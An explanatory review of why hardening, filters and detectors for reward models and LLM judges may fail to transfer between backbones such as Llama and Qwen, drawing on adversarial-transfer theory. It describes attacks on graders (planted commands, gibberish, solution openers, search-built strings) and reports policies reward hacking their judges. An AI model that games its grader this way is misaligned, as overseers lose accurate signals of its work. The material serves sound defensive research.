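# Why reward-model defenses can fail to transfer across model families

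## What are reward models and judges, and what does it mean for a defense to transfer?

Reward models and judges are language models that evaluate the output of other AI systems. A reward model returns a number, while a judge returns a verdict in words, such as "Yes, correct". The word *grader* covers both. Developers use graders because training and testing a modern system takes far more judgments than people could make, such as which of two replies is better, or whether an answer is correct or safe.

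Graders make mistakes, and some are easy to exploit. For example, a worthless answer with the right surface features can earn a high score. Researchers have built defenses against this, but they build and test each one on particular models, which developers often replace. There is no general answer yet to whether a defense will still work on the new model.

### From backbone to grader

Developers usually build a grader from a backbone, a pretrained language model such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma. Each of these is a model family, a line of models from one developer that share an architecture, a tokenizer and much of their training. The tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the units the model processes. At each token, the backbone computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state. In ordinary use, a final layer turns the hidden state into one score, called a logit, for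 each token in the vocabulary, and the logits determine which token comes next.

To make a reward model, developers swap that final layer for a much smaller one. Write x for the prompt, y for the response and h(x, y) for the hidden state at the last token. The reward is then

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

where w holds one weight for each number in h, and the dot means "multiply them pair by pair and add up". As Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, describe the standard setup, w starts out random. Whatever the grader knows about language at that point comes from the backbone. Training then adjusts w, and usually the backbone's own weights as well.

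The training data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label from a person or another model marking the better one. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores into a probability. If a is the preferred response and b the rejected one,

P(a beats b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points raises that chance to about 88%. Training minimizes the loss −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where a is the preferred response. The loss is about 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2 and about 2.13 when it trails by 2. Nathan Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A reward of 3 therefore has no fixed meaning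 across reward models, and anyone who applies a score cutoff to a new grader has to set it again. Process reward models, which are common in mathematics, score each step of a solution separately.

A judge needs no new layer. The developer writes a prompt containing the question, the response and often a reference answer, and asks for a verdict. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, express the verdict of a yes/no judge as the gap between two logits:

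F = z(No) − z(Yes) = (u(No) − u(Yes)) · h + c

Here u(No) and u(Yes) are the weights the model's output layer already holds for the two tokens, and c is a constant. The judge answers "No" if F is above zero and "Yes" if it is below zero. The first generated token determined the verdict in all 2,200 prompts that Li and colleagues checked for this, 1,200 of them under attack.

Both formulas measure how far a single hidden state points in one direction, so an answer that pushes the hidden state that way gets a good result whatever its merit. The distinction between reward models and judges is also less sharp than the names suggest. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) describes a model trained to answer "Yes" or "No", whose probability of "Yes" serves as a numerical score. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines "judge" broadly enough to include models that compare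 two answers or rank a list, as well as those that answer yes or no.

### What graders are for

The most consequential use is reinforcement learning. The grader scores responses from the model being trained, called the policy, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. With a yes/no judge, the score can be as crude as 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No".

Developers also use graders in best-of-N sampling, where a model writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, tested this with 16 answers per prompt. The same ranking can filter data for later training. Developers and researchers also use judges to evaluate which of several systems is better.

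The effect of a grader's error depends on how the grader is used. In evaluation, the error makes a reported score wrong. In best-of-N sampling, it leads to a bad answer being chosen, but only from the N answers sampled. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns to keep producing the kind of answer that the grader wrongly rewards.

### Outside attackers and policies in training

A grader can be fooled in two quite different ways. In the first, a person tries to get a particular verdict. For example, the survey by Al Masoud and colleagues includes a prompt-injection attack, in which an attacker plants text in a submission so that the judge selects the attacker's response.

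The second process involves no attacker. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, so if the grader overrates some kind of bad answer and the policy happens to produce one, training leads it to produce more. The result is reward hacking, in which the policy scores well without doing the task well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes this as a distribution shift. Developers fit the reward model on one distribution of prompts and responses, but optimization moves the policy to another, where the reward model's predictions may not be accurate. Optimization also moves the policy toward the responses that the reward model scores too high.

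*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure discovered by accident during a training run with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge. The policy's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, mostly generic solution openers with no solution after them, yet the judge kept approving them. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) provoked the failure on purpose by training policies on competition mathematics with only a process reward model as guide. Rewards rose above 0.9 out of 1 while accuracy stayed below 4%. The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and would have struggled with such problems anyway, so the important result is that the reward rose so high without accuracy.

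The distinction affects which defenses can help. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Li and colleagues put the perplexity of strings from gradient-based attacks, which use the target model's internals, between 1 million and 100 million. The strings in their own study, chosen to resemble what a policy might really write, have perplexities between 1 and 100, so a filter that catches gibberish from gradient-based attacks would miss them. A gradient-based attacker also needs the grader's weights, whereas a policy in training needs only its scores. A grader that passes a test against one of these threats may still fail against the other.

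### Hardening, filters and detectors

Hardening means changing the grader so that known attacks stop working, usually by training it further. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples to a set of 160,000 graded ones. Each new example contained only the first sentence of a solution, labeled "NO". They fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen model on the combined set, and the resulting judges accepted almost none of the tricks in the test. Hardening can also change the training loss. Hong and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the rewards in each training batch toward a sum of zero, which discourages extreme scores.

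Input filtering cleans or blocks text before it reaches the grader, without changing the grader itself. How well this works depends on which text fools the grader. Li and colleagues imitated a strict filter by discarding every attack string that contained special symbols, role markers, verdict words or references to the answer. The attacks' success rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4% against Omni-Judge, a judge built on Llama, but only from 98.3% to 94.5% against a 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge, because ordinary words also fooled that judge.

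A detector is a separate test that flags suspicious answers. It can read the answer's text or the grader's internal activations. The simplest detector that reads activations is a probe, a small classifier that is often linear. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to find answers that exploit weaknesses in a fixed reward model. It trains a second model, the auditor, to recognize those answers from the reward model's internal representations.

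### What "transfer" can mean

Suppose a team has defended a judge built on Llama and now wants to build its judge on Qwen. Someone who says that the defense transfers could be referring to the finished defense, the method or the evidence.

The team might reuse the finished defense unchanged. This is easy with a text filter, though the Omni-Judge and Qwen figures above suggest it may not achieve much. A probe is harder to move. Its weights match the hidden state of one model, and the new backbone's hidden state may have a different length. Even if the lengths agree, the hundredth number in one model has no particular relation to the hundredth number in the other, so the probe needs some translation between them. Hardening is the most difficult to move, because it changes the grader's own weights. Li and colleagues store these changes in an adapter, a small set of additions to the backbone's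 weight matrices, and an adapter doesn't fit a backbone whose matrices have different shapes.

The team could instead rerun the recipe, training again on Qwen with the same data, loss and settings. For reward models in general, Malik and colleagues recommend copying the recipe of a top-scoring model rather than its checkpoint (the saved weights), since policies often learned much less from reward models from a different lineage. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) reran a recipe on 40 backbones. The best backbone in each size class beat the usual Llama choice by 3% to 14%. They measured how accurately the reward models ranked answers, not how well they resisted attack, so their result shows only that one recipe can yield graders of quite different quality. They also searched for a new learning rate for every backbone.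 "The same recipe" nearly always leaves room for such adjustments, and a defense that works only after retuning has transferred in a weaker sense than one that works at once.

The option that takes the least work is to change the backbone and cite the robustness result from the previous judge, which carries over only a conclusion. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Auditor* that accuracy on a fixed test set can hide weaknesses even in the model tested, such as a loss of confidence when a prompt contains typos or a response comes in another format. A result from the previous judge has this limitation, and the new judge may also behave differently from the old one.

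Testing one defended grader against new attacks measures how broad the defense is, not whether it transfers, though it can sound like a transfer test. Li and colleagues, for example, harden a judge with attack strings found on models of its own family, then test it with strings found on other families. These are held-out attacks, meaning attacks that played no part in building the defense. A judge could resist every family's attacks even if the recipe used to harden it fails on the next backbone. A recipe could also work equally well on five backbones, but only against the attacks used to build each defense.

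### The metrics, with an invented example

Suppose a judge correctly rejects 1,000 wrong answers. An attack then modifies those answers, and the judge accepts 300 of them. Its false-positive rate under this attack is 30%. Li and colleagues calculate the rate this way, excluding wrong answers that the judge accepted before the attack, so that its ordinary mistakes aren't counted as successes of the attack.

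After hardening the judge, the team repeats the test. The judge now accepts none of the 1,000 wrong answers when they use the known attacks, but it accepts 320 when they use attacks found on another model family. Testing only the known attacks would miss this weakness. How much the hardening helped against the outside attacks depends on how often they worked before. If they had fooled the judge 310 times, the hardening gave no protection against them. If they had fooled it 900 times, the hardening cut their successes by almost two thirds, but nobody should trust the judge yet. A fair comparison needs the success rates of both sets of attacks before and after the hardening.

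Percentages from different papers may also not be comparable because researchers test and count attacks differently. They may replace the whole answer with the attack string or append the string to a real but wrong solution. Li and colleagues treat replacement as a worst case. Researchers also often try many strings and count the judge as fooled on an answer if any string works, which raises the rate as the set grows. In Li and colleagues' replacement tests, the median single string had a false-positive rate of 30.3%, while the full sets exceeded 90% in 22 of 24 pairings of judge and dataset.

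A judge that rejects everything has a false-positive rate of zero but is useless, so we also need to measure the true-positive rate, the share of right answers that the judge accepts. Say the invented judge accepted 980 of 1,000 right answers before hardening and 975 afterward. Its true-positive rate fell from 98% to 97.5%, a small loss. If it had fallen to 60%, the judge would have become safer mainly by rejecting more answers, and a policy in training would lose the reward for many of its right answers.

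Detectors need another measure because most of them give a suspicion score instead of a verdict. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and guessing gives 50%. If the team's detector had an AUROC of 95% on Llama and 55% on Qwen, it would be close to useless on Qwen.

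A high AUROC on the new backbone wouldn't be enough to show that the defense transfers either, since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the detector ranks answers as well as before, but all its scores are so much higher on Qwen that the old alarm threshold flags nearly every honest answer. The AUROC would still be 95%, but the team would need labeled examples from the new model to choose a new threshold.

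## Why would an attack or a defense carry over from one model to another?

An attack carries over when two models share a weakness. Transferring a defense is harder because the new model may also have weaknesses that the old one lacked. Most of the theory behind both statements comes from research between 2013 and 2019 on classifiers, models that sort inputs such as pictures into categories.

### Transfer between image classifiers

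Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture. The changed picture is called an adversarial example. They split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves, trained networks on each half, and tried each network's adversarial examples on the others. The smallest changes that fooled one network fooled networks from the other half 5% to 8% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes without altering their direction, the rate rose to between 22% and 50%, while random noise still caused errors less than 3% of the time. The two halves shared no images, so these weaknesses couldn't all be accidents of one training set.

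Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, used transfer to attack commercial systems they couldn't inspect. They trained a simple model to imitate classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using the answers to 800 queries, and then made images that fooled the imitation. Amazon's classifier mislabeled 96.19% of these images and Google's mislabeled 88.94%. Transfer rates varied much more in their tests across types of model. Decision trees mislabeled 47% to 89% of the adversarial examples, depending on the type of model used to make them, but a neural network mislabeled 1% to 38%.

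Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered the first explanation, that neural networks behave almost linearly. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, then measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries, the places where their answers change. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than an image was to either one. A change that goes a little past the first boundary will therefore usually cross the second, which fits the higher rates that Szegedy and colleagues got from larger changes. But Tramèr and colleagues also built a version of the digit task in which adversarial examples did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model.

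### Shared features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that separately trained models have the same weaknesses because they learn the same fragile features from their data. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. In a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, which means it helps predict the label. It is robust if it still helps after an attacker makes the worst small change to x. Ordinary training favors useful features whether or not they are robust. Models with similar training data are likely to learn many of the same fragile features, and an attack on one of those features works on all the models that learned it.

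The solution openers that fooled the Qwen judge in the previous section may be a fragile feature for a grader, since they often come before a correct answer in ordinary data.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues made small changes to training pictures so that a standard classifier mislabeled them, then kept the wrong labels. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labeled a cat. They trained new classifiers on these pictures and tested them on ordinary pictures with correct labels. When the wrong labels followed a fixed rule, a classifier got 43.7% right on ten categories, where guessing would get 10%. What a person could see in the training pictures didn't match the labels, so the classifier must have learned from the small changes, which therefore carried real information about the categories.

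They also trained five network architectures on one of these datasets. The architectures that learned the most from it were also fooled most often by the original classifier's adversarial examples. Five architectures is a small sample, but the result is what we would expect if shared features cause transfer.

Shared features don't explain every weakness. Ilyas and colleagues describe work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer and can't be used to train a good classifier. A model can therefore have weaknesses of its own as well as ones that come from its data.

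### How much of an attack's effect survives

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a simple estimate of how well an attack transfers. Call the model used to build the attack the source and the model under attack the target. Let L(x) be the target's loss on an input x, which is higher the more wrong the target is. The gradient g_t shows how quickly that loss rises as each number in x increases. For a small change d,

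L(x + d) ≈ L(x) + d · g_t

The attacker has only the source model, so they use its gradient, g_s. If the change can have length e at most, the best way to raise the source's loss is to go that far along g_s:

d = e × g_s / |g_s|

Here |g_s| is the length of g_s. Putting this d into the first formula shows that the target's loss rises by about

e × |g_t| × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with access to the target would follow g_t itself and raise the loss by e × |g_t|. The transferred attack keeps a fraction cos θ of that effect.

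Suppose that e is 1, |g_t| is 5 and the cosine is 0.2. The best step against the target raises its loss by 5, and the transferred step raises it by 1. A step five times as long could make up the difference, provided the approximation still holds at that distance. A cosine of 0.2, an angle of about 78 degrees, is more alignment than chance would usually produce, because a digit image has 784 pixels and two random directions in a space that large rarely have a cosine above 0.1.

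The success rate of transferred attacks depends on how close the inputs already are to the target's decision boundary, so a cosine of 0.2 doesn't mean that 20% of attacks transfer. In this example, the transferred step succeeds if the target gives the wrong answer once its loss has risen by 0.8, but fails if the loss has to rise by 2. The same cosine could go with a success rate near 0% or near 100%.

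The length of g_t matters too. The cosine is the same whichever model is the source, but one model's loss may be much more sensitive to small changes to the input than the other's. Attacks could then transfer well in one direction and badly in the other. Demontis and colleagues also found that attacks transfer better when the source model's loss changes little after retraining on new data. If it changes a lot, an attack may exploit a quirk that the target doesn't have.

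The same geometry suggests why fixing one weakness may achieve little. Tramèr and colleagues proved that up to 1/c² mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of c with the same gradient. For a cosine of 0.2, that allows 25 directions, so a defense that removed the target's sensitivity to one would leave the other 24. In one pair of digit classifiers, the team found an average of 44 separate directions that fooled the source, of which about 25 also fooled the target. In a pair of convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, the averages were only 15 and 2.

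### What changes with language models

The derivation assumes that an attacker can change the input by a tiny amount, but an attacker working with text has to replace whole tokens. Attackers therefore find many text attacks by search, with or without gradients as a guide. Gradients are also harder to compare between language models. Two image classifiers can receive the same pixels, but each language model turns tokens into its own lists of numbers, so a Llama gradient and a Qwen gradient have no common coordinates. Even within one model, Llama-2-7B, *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) found that the success of attacks built from predicted gradients followed the cosine only loosely.

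Early results on chat models were inconsistent. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) studied jailbreaks, attacks that get a chat model to comply with harmful requests, on 13 open models. Text optimized on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model did not reliably work on the 13-billion-parameter version, or vice versa. But some of these attacks had little effect to transfer, since those optimized on the larger model raised its own rate of harmful replies by an average of only 4 percentage points. Models that had learned to refuse only from example replies were much easier to attack than models trained on preferences, which suggests that training after the backbone stage also matters.

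Later work found more transfer, but it was still uneven. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), attacks built on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than attacks built on Qwen did on Llama 3.2. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) optimized text attacks on pairs of models that accept both images and text, then tried them on 14 others. The same attack could succeed 0% of the time on one model and 100% on another. They found some sign that attacks transferred better between models with the same language backbone.

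Gupta and colleagues also explain why attacks on a model's internal state transfer less easily than attacks on its input. If a model computes its output as w · h(x), like the reward model in the previous section, rotating the hidden state h and adjusting w to compensate produces a second model with the same output for every text. Any attack text that works on one model therefore works on the other. But if an attacker adds a fixed list of numbers directly to the hidden state, the best addition for the first model keeps only a fraction of its effect on the second. That fraction equals the cosine between w and a rotated copy of w. When the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the rotation is random, the fraction averages about 1% in size, and half the time the addition pushes the output the wrong way.

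Their experiments agreed with this. They attacked language models with optimized lists of numbers that take the place of tokens at the start of a prompt. These attacks almost always failed on other models, even ones whose hidden states had the same length, but they did transfer between models whose internal representations were closely aligned. Probes are also tied to one model's hidden state, so two graders could be fooled by exactly the same texts and still need different probes.

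*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, reports that attacks aiming for a particular wrong label rarely produce that label on another model, although they may still cause some error. This limit on transfer doesn't protect yes/no judges, because they have only one possible wrong answer, so any error is the one the attacker wants.

### Why defenses face a harder test

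If model A has weaknesses 1 to 10 and model B has weaknesses 6 to 15, they share five. An attacker who has found all of A's weaknesses can use those five against B, and needs only one.

Suppose a team builds a defense that covers A's ten weaknesses and uses it on B. Even if it works perfectly there, it covers only weaknesses 6 to 10, the same five that let the attacker succeed on both models, and leaves 11 to 15 open. If the models had shared nine weaknesses instead of five, the defense would still have left one of B's open.

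As with the invented judge in the previous section, a test that uses only the known attacks would miss B's other five weaknesses, since all ten of A's attacks fail on the defended B. The team would find those five only by searching for attacks on B itself. Reinforcement learning does something like this search when B is the grader, since the policy learns from B's scores.

Real weaknesses, unlike those in the example, aren't equally easy to find. If a policy would almost never produce the text that exploits weaknesses 11 to 15, the defense might be good enough for training and still fail against a determined attacker. The example may also overstate the defense, which might not fully close even the weaknesses it targets. Tramèr and colleagues tested an image classifier hardened by training on adversarial examples. The average gap between its decision boundary and that of an undefended classifier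 was 0.63, compared with 0.32 when neither was hardened. An attack built on the undefended classifier needed a change of about 2.3 to cross the hardened boundary, less than the 5 the attackers were allowed. They suggest that such hardening can hide the gradients an attacker would use, while not moving the boundary very far. A hardened model may then resist attacks built from its own gradients but still fail against attacks built on another model.

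### When shared weaknesses help the defender

Conversely, if B had the same ten weaknesses as A, a defense that covered them all could protect both. A defense could also protect several models without a list of attacks, by acting on whatever causes their shared weaknesses.

In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) tried this on five chat models. They trained each one so that its internal representations of harmful prompts became less like those of a second model, with extra training goals to preserve its normal behavior. They used no attack examples. Jailbreaks built on 20 source models then succeeded at most 1.1% of the time on any of the five, compared with 36% on Mistral before the defense. This is good evidence that a training recipe can carry over, although they chose the second model and some settings separately for each chat model, and they did not move a finished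 defense from one model to another.

The defense was less reliable against attacks built directly on the defended models. Attacks on the numbers that represent the input tokens still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models. An attack that rewords the request succeeded 42% of the time on Llama-3, down only slightly from 50%. Similarity between models also doesn't fully explain why attacks transfer, since more similar models shared more attacks within a family but not across families.

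A defense can rely on attacks transferring between models. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, screen prompts with a very small model before a large chat model receives them. The small model, with about 125 million parameters in one version, writes 20 draft replies. A safety classifier checks each draft, and the system blocks the prompt if more than 15% of the drafts (at least four) are unsafe. This can catch a jailbreak built for the large model even if it only sometimes works on the small one, because ordinary prompts produced almost no unsafe drafts.

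On average, this let through 32.4% fewer jailbreaks than the same classifier reading only the prompt, and 17.4% fewer than the classifier reading the large model's full reply. All three methods handled about 98% of harmless prompts correctly. But the results varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 and 45 percentage points for the two comparisons. Most of the gain over reading only the prompt came from a gradient-based attack, for which failures fell by 57%, compared with only 7.7% for an attack that evolves its prompts by trial and error.

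That difference matches how well the attacks transferred. The gradient-based jailbreaks worked on some of the small models up to 88% of the time, while the evolved ones' success rates peaked at 53% and were mostly below 20%. An attacker who knew about the screen could look for prompts that fool the large model but not the small one. Cai and colleagues argue that differences between the models' tokenizers would make such prompts hard to find, but they did not test this.

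## Do graders built on different backbones share the same weaknesses?

Graders built on different backbones share some weaknesses but not all. The same flawed arguments and planted commands fool judges from several developers, but a search aimed at one reward model can find failures that another doesn't have. These findings differ partly because the experiments tested for different things.

### A search for responses that divide reward models

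*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduced Adv-RM, which trains a policy to attack a target reward model. Adv-RM rewards the policy for responses that the target scores high and a second reward model scores low. When the two models disagree this sharply, the response is probably a bad one that the target has misjudged, so researchers can find failures without reading thousands of responses.

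Write r₁ for the target's score and r₂ for the second model's score, each rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a prompt x and a response y, the attack policy earns

r₁(x, y) − λ × r₂(x, y)

as long as r₁(x, y) is above a threshold, which is the target's average score for ordinary responses to that prompt. Below the threshold the policy earns much less, so it can't succeed by writing nonsense that both models reject. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 8 to 12, which makes a low score from the second model count for far more than a high score from the target.

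Suppose λ is 10 and the threshold is 0. A response with r₁ = 0.5 and r₂ = −2 earns 20.5, while one with r₁ = 3 and r₂ = 1 earns −7, even though the target scores the second response much higher. In a controlled experiment with small Llama reward models, 93% of attacks succeeded with the extra weight, compared with 16% when both scores had equal weight.

The team then attacked three public reward models that did well on RewardBench, a benchmark of how accurately reward models rank responses. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model is built on Gemma 2. Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron is built on Llama 3.1, and its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-340B belongs to its own Nemotron-4 line. Four people compared the responses in about 50 pairs per model without knowing which method had produced them. They confirmed that the reward model had preferred the worse response in 100% of the attacks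 on Skywork, 83% on Llama-Nemotron and 79% on Nemotron-340B. When the team instead trained a policy for too long on the reward model's score alone, people confirmed only 18% to 24% of the resulting failures.

The three models failed in different ways. Skywork gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron rewarded long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-340B rewarded text without punctuation. Attacks involving Skywork transferred weakly, and attacks did not transfer between the two Nvidia models at all.

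### How much of the difference comes from the method

Adv-RM searches for disagreement between reward models, so it will tend to find weaknesses that the second model doesn't share. In the example from the previous section, model A had weaknesses 1 to 10 and model B had weaknesses 6 to 15. If Adv-RM attacked A with B as its second model, it would find weaknesses 1 to 5 and miss 6 to 10, which both models share. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a bad response if all the reward models rate it highly.

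The problem affects some of the transfer results more than others. Llama-Nemotron was the second model in the attacks on both Skywork and Nemotron-340B. Those attacks were rewarded partly for scoring badly on Llama-Nemotron, so their failure to transfer to it is weak evidence that the models have separate weaknesses. The attacks on Llama-Nemotron used an unnamed in-house model as the second model, so their failure to transfer to Nemotron-340B is better evidence, unless the in-house model resembles Nemotron-340B.

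The same data hint at a shared weakness. Two language models checked the attacks alongside human judges. Meta's Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron, compared with 71% for DeepSeek-R1 and 83% for the human judges. On the other two targets, Llama 405B confirmed 99% and 82%, close to the human figures. Responses that fooled a Llama reward model may therefore have fooled a Llama judge too. But a verdict counted only if the judge gave the same one after the two responses were swapped, so a judge whose verdicts often changed with the order would also produce a low figure.

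Other recent attacks on reward models don't settle the question. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) made meaningless text outscore GPT-5's answers 98% to 100% of the time on a Llama reward model and 93% to 98% of the time on a Qwen one. They optimized the attack separately on each model, so the gibberish that one overrates may not be the gibberish that the other does. All eight reward models tested in *HARVE* (2026) also had weaknesses, but these differed by model and by type of flaw.

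### Hardening a reward model with its own failures

Bukharin and colleagues also used their attacks as training data. They paired each attack response with an ordinary response that the target had scored above average, and labeled the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. They attacked the new model and repeated the process, and after two rounds their attack no longer worked.

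Policies trained with the hardened reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with an ordinary one. This is stronger evidence than the failure of the attack, because those policies were optimized only for a high score, not for disagreement with a second model. Ordinary accuracy did not suffer, with the RewardBench score rising slightly from 83.3% to 84.0%. The main benefit was stability, since the best policy in the controlled experiment was only a little better than before. The process took about three times as much computing as standard training. Adding many more than 1,000 examples made the resulting policies worse, possibly because the attack responses were too similar.

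Bukharin and colleagues attacked reward models built on different backbones but hardened only those built on Llama-3.1-8B, so their results don't show whether the recipe transfers. It may, because it starts by searching for the current model's failures. A team that reran it on Qwen would therefore train against Qwen's weaknesses. Reusing the 1,000 Llama examples on Qwen would be a weaker defense if the two models fail in different ways.

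### Attacks that carry over between judges

Studies of judges report much more transfer. In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) planted commands in text graded by five judges. Three were open models (two sizes of Gemma 3 and a small Llama 3.2), and the other two were GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which the study called "frontier" models, though much stronger ones have since replaced them. They counted an attack as successful if it moved the score by at least 2 points or changed the verdict in a comparison. They then tested attacks that had worked on one judge against others.

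| Attack | Direct, open judges | Open to open | Direct, frontier judges | Frontier to frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 61.4% | 62.6% | 31.1% | 25.2% |
| Rare words, then a command | 50.6% | 50.5% | 27.0% | 20.8% |
| Command inside relevant-looking text | 61.0% | 61.0% | 39.9% | 29.4% |
| Attack found by search | 68.1% | 58.3% | 44.3% | 31.8% |

Transfer rates of 50% to 63% between open judges have to be compared with the direct rates before they can count as evidence of shared weaknesses. If the open judges tended to fail on the same texts, an attack that had worked on one should work more often than average on another. For the first three attacks, it worked about as often as an unselected attack. The open judges were about equally easy to fool with planted commands, but success on one barely predicted success on another. Two of the six directions between open judges were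 also between the two Gemma models, so the figures don't measure only transfer between families.

The attack found by search is the only one of the four that adapts to a particular judge. It was the most effective when used directly on open judges, but was about 10 percentage points less effective when transferred to another judge. Maloyan and Namiot also found that a committee of judges with different architectures resisted attacks better than one with a single architecture. We would expect this if different architectures fail on partly different texts.

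A subtler attack transferred to judges from other developers. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to write instructions for a second model that answered questions. They rewarded the small model when the answers scored highly with Command R+, a judge made by Cohere. The answers never addressed the judge directly, and people who knew about the possible attacks flagged 14% of them as manipulated, compared with 12% of ordinary answers.

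For one answering model, the attack raised the average score from Command R+ by 0.64 on a 10-point scale. It also raised the scores from three judges not used in training: by 0.49 from GPT-3.5, 0.31 from GPT-4o-mini and 0.42 from Claude Haiku. But the answers were no better, as human ratings barely changed, from 6.22 to 6.24, and accuracy on mathematics and reasoning questions across the answering models fell slightly, from 45.9% to 44.2%. Alazraki and colleagues suggest that the judges were responding to a neater layout, with more headings and clearly separated steps.

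They compared this with a fixed phrase that earlier researchers had found by searching for words that raise a judge's score. The phrase lowered the average score from all three unseen judges, by 0.08 to 0.34. Judges from different developers may all give tidy answers higher scores but may not all respond the same way to one odd phrase. The gains were small, and a slightly higher average score is a milder failure than accepting a wrong answer as correct.

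The widest test covers typed decision models, a newer kind of grader that returns a probability, a choice from a list or a level on a scale instead of text. Some web services act on these decisions automatically. In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built attacks on a commercial model called Jev, using its answers to refine each attempt, then tried the same attacks, unchanged, on eight open models. The attacks reversed 46% of Jev's correct decisions and between 34% and 52% of the open models'. Repeating a question without an attack almost never changed the answer, with an error rate of 0.17% for Jev.

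The average hides large differences between types of attack:

| Attack | Jev | Eight open models |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed argument for a wrong answer | 77.2% | 55.0–96.0% |
| Someone else's stated opinion | 57.5% | 53.8–90.8% |
| Command to ignore the task | 92.0% | 52.8–89.7% |
| Small spelling changes | 24.1% | 6.7–12.7% |
| Reworded sentence | 8.0% | 5.3–13.6% |
| Evidence in a different order | 72.0% | 5.9–50.0% |
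| Extra options that are nearly right | 8.3% | 17.3–83.9% |

Arguments and commands remained effective on every model. Spelling changes lost about half their effect or more. Reordered evidence became less effective on all eight models, although Jev's figure for that attack is based on only 25 questions. Two models that choose an answer by measuring its similarity to the input had the highest rates for nearly correct options. For those models, this method seems to matter more than any weakness they share with Jev.

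These figures have some of the same limits as the transfer rates between judges. In a sample of Jev's decisions, first attempts reversed only 13%, while fully refined attacks reversed 43%. The open models received the refined versions, so their high rates could mean either that the refinement found a weakness they share with Jev or that any decent argument would have worked. Hu and colleagues also group the models by how they produce an answer, not by backbone, so some may share a backbone.

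An added argument can also change which answer is correct. A good grader should then change its decision, and if several good graders did, the attack would appear to transfer. Hu and colleagues used language models to remove such cases. Another model checked 52 of the successful attacks and agreed with the first round of this review on 75% of them. A stricter second round removed more cases, but some invalid ones probably remain.

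### Does the kind of attack explain the contrast?

One explanation for these results is that graders share broad weaknesses but also have narrow ones of their own. A grader might give higher scores to confident reasoning or clearly structured answers, or follow instructions wherever they appear. An attack that exploits one of these broad weaknesses should work on many graders, as attacks on shared features do across image classifiers, while an attack that depends on an exact sequence of tokens may work on only one model.

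Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, trying 15 attacks on four judges of machine translation. Some attacks inserted fixed text, such as fake reasoning in favor of a bad translation. Others used a search to optimize the text, sometimes on a different model from the judge under attack.

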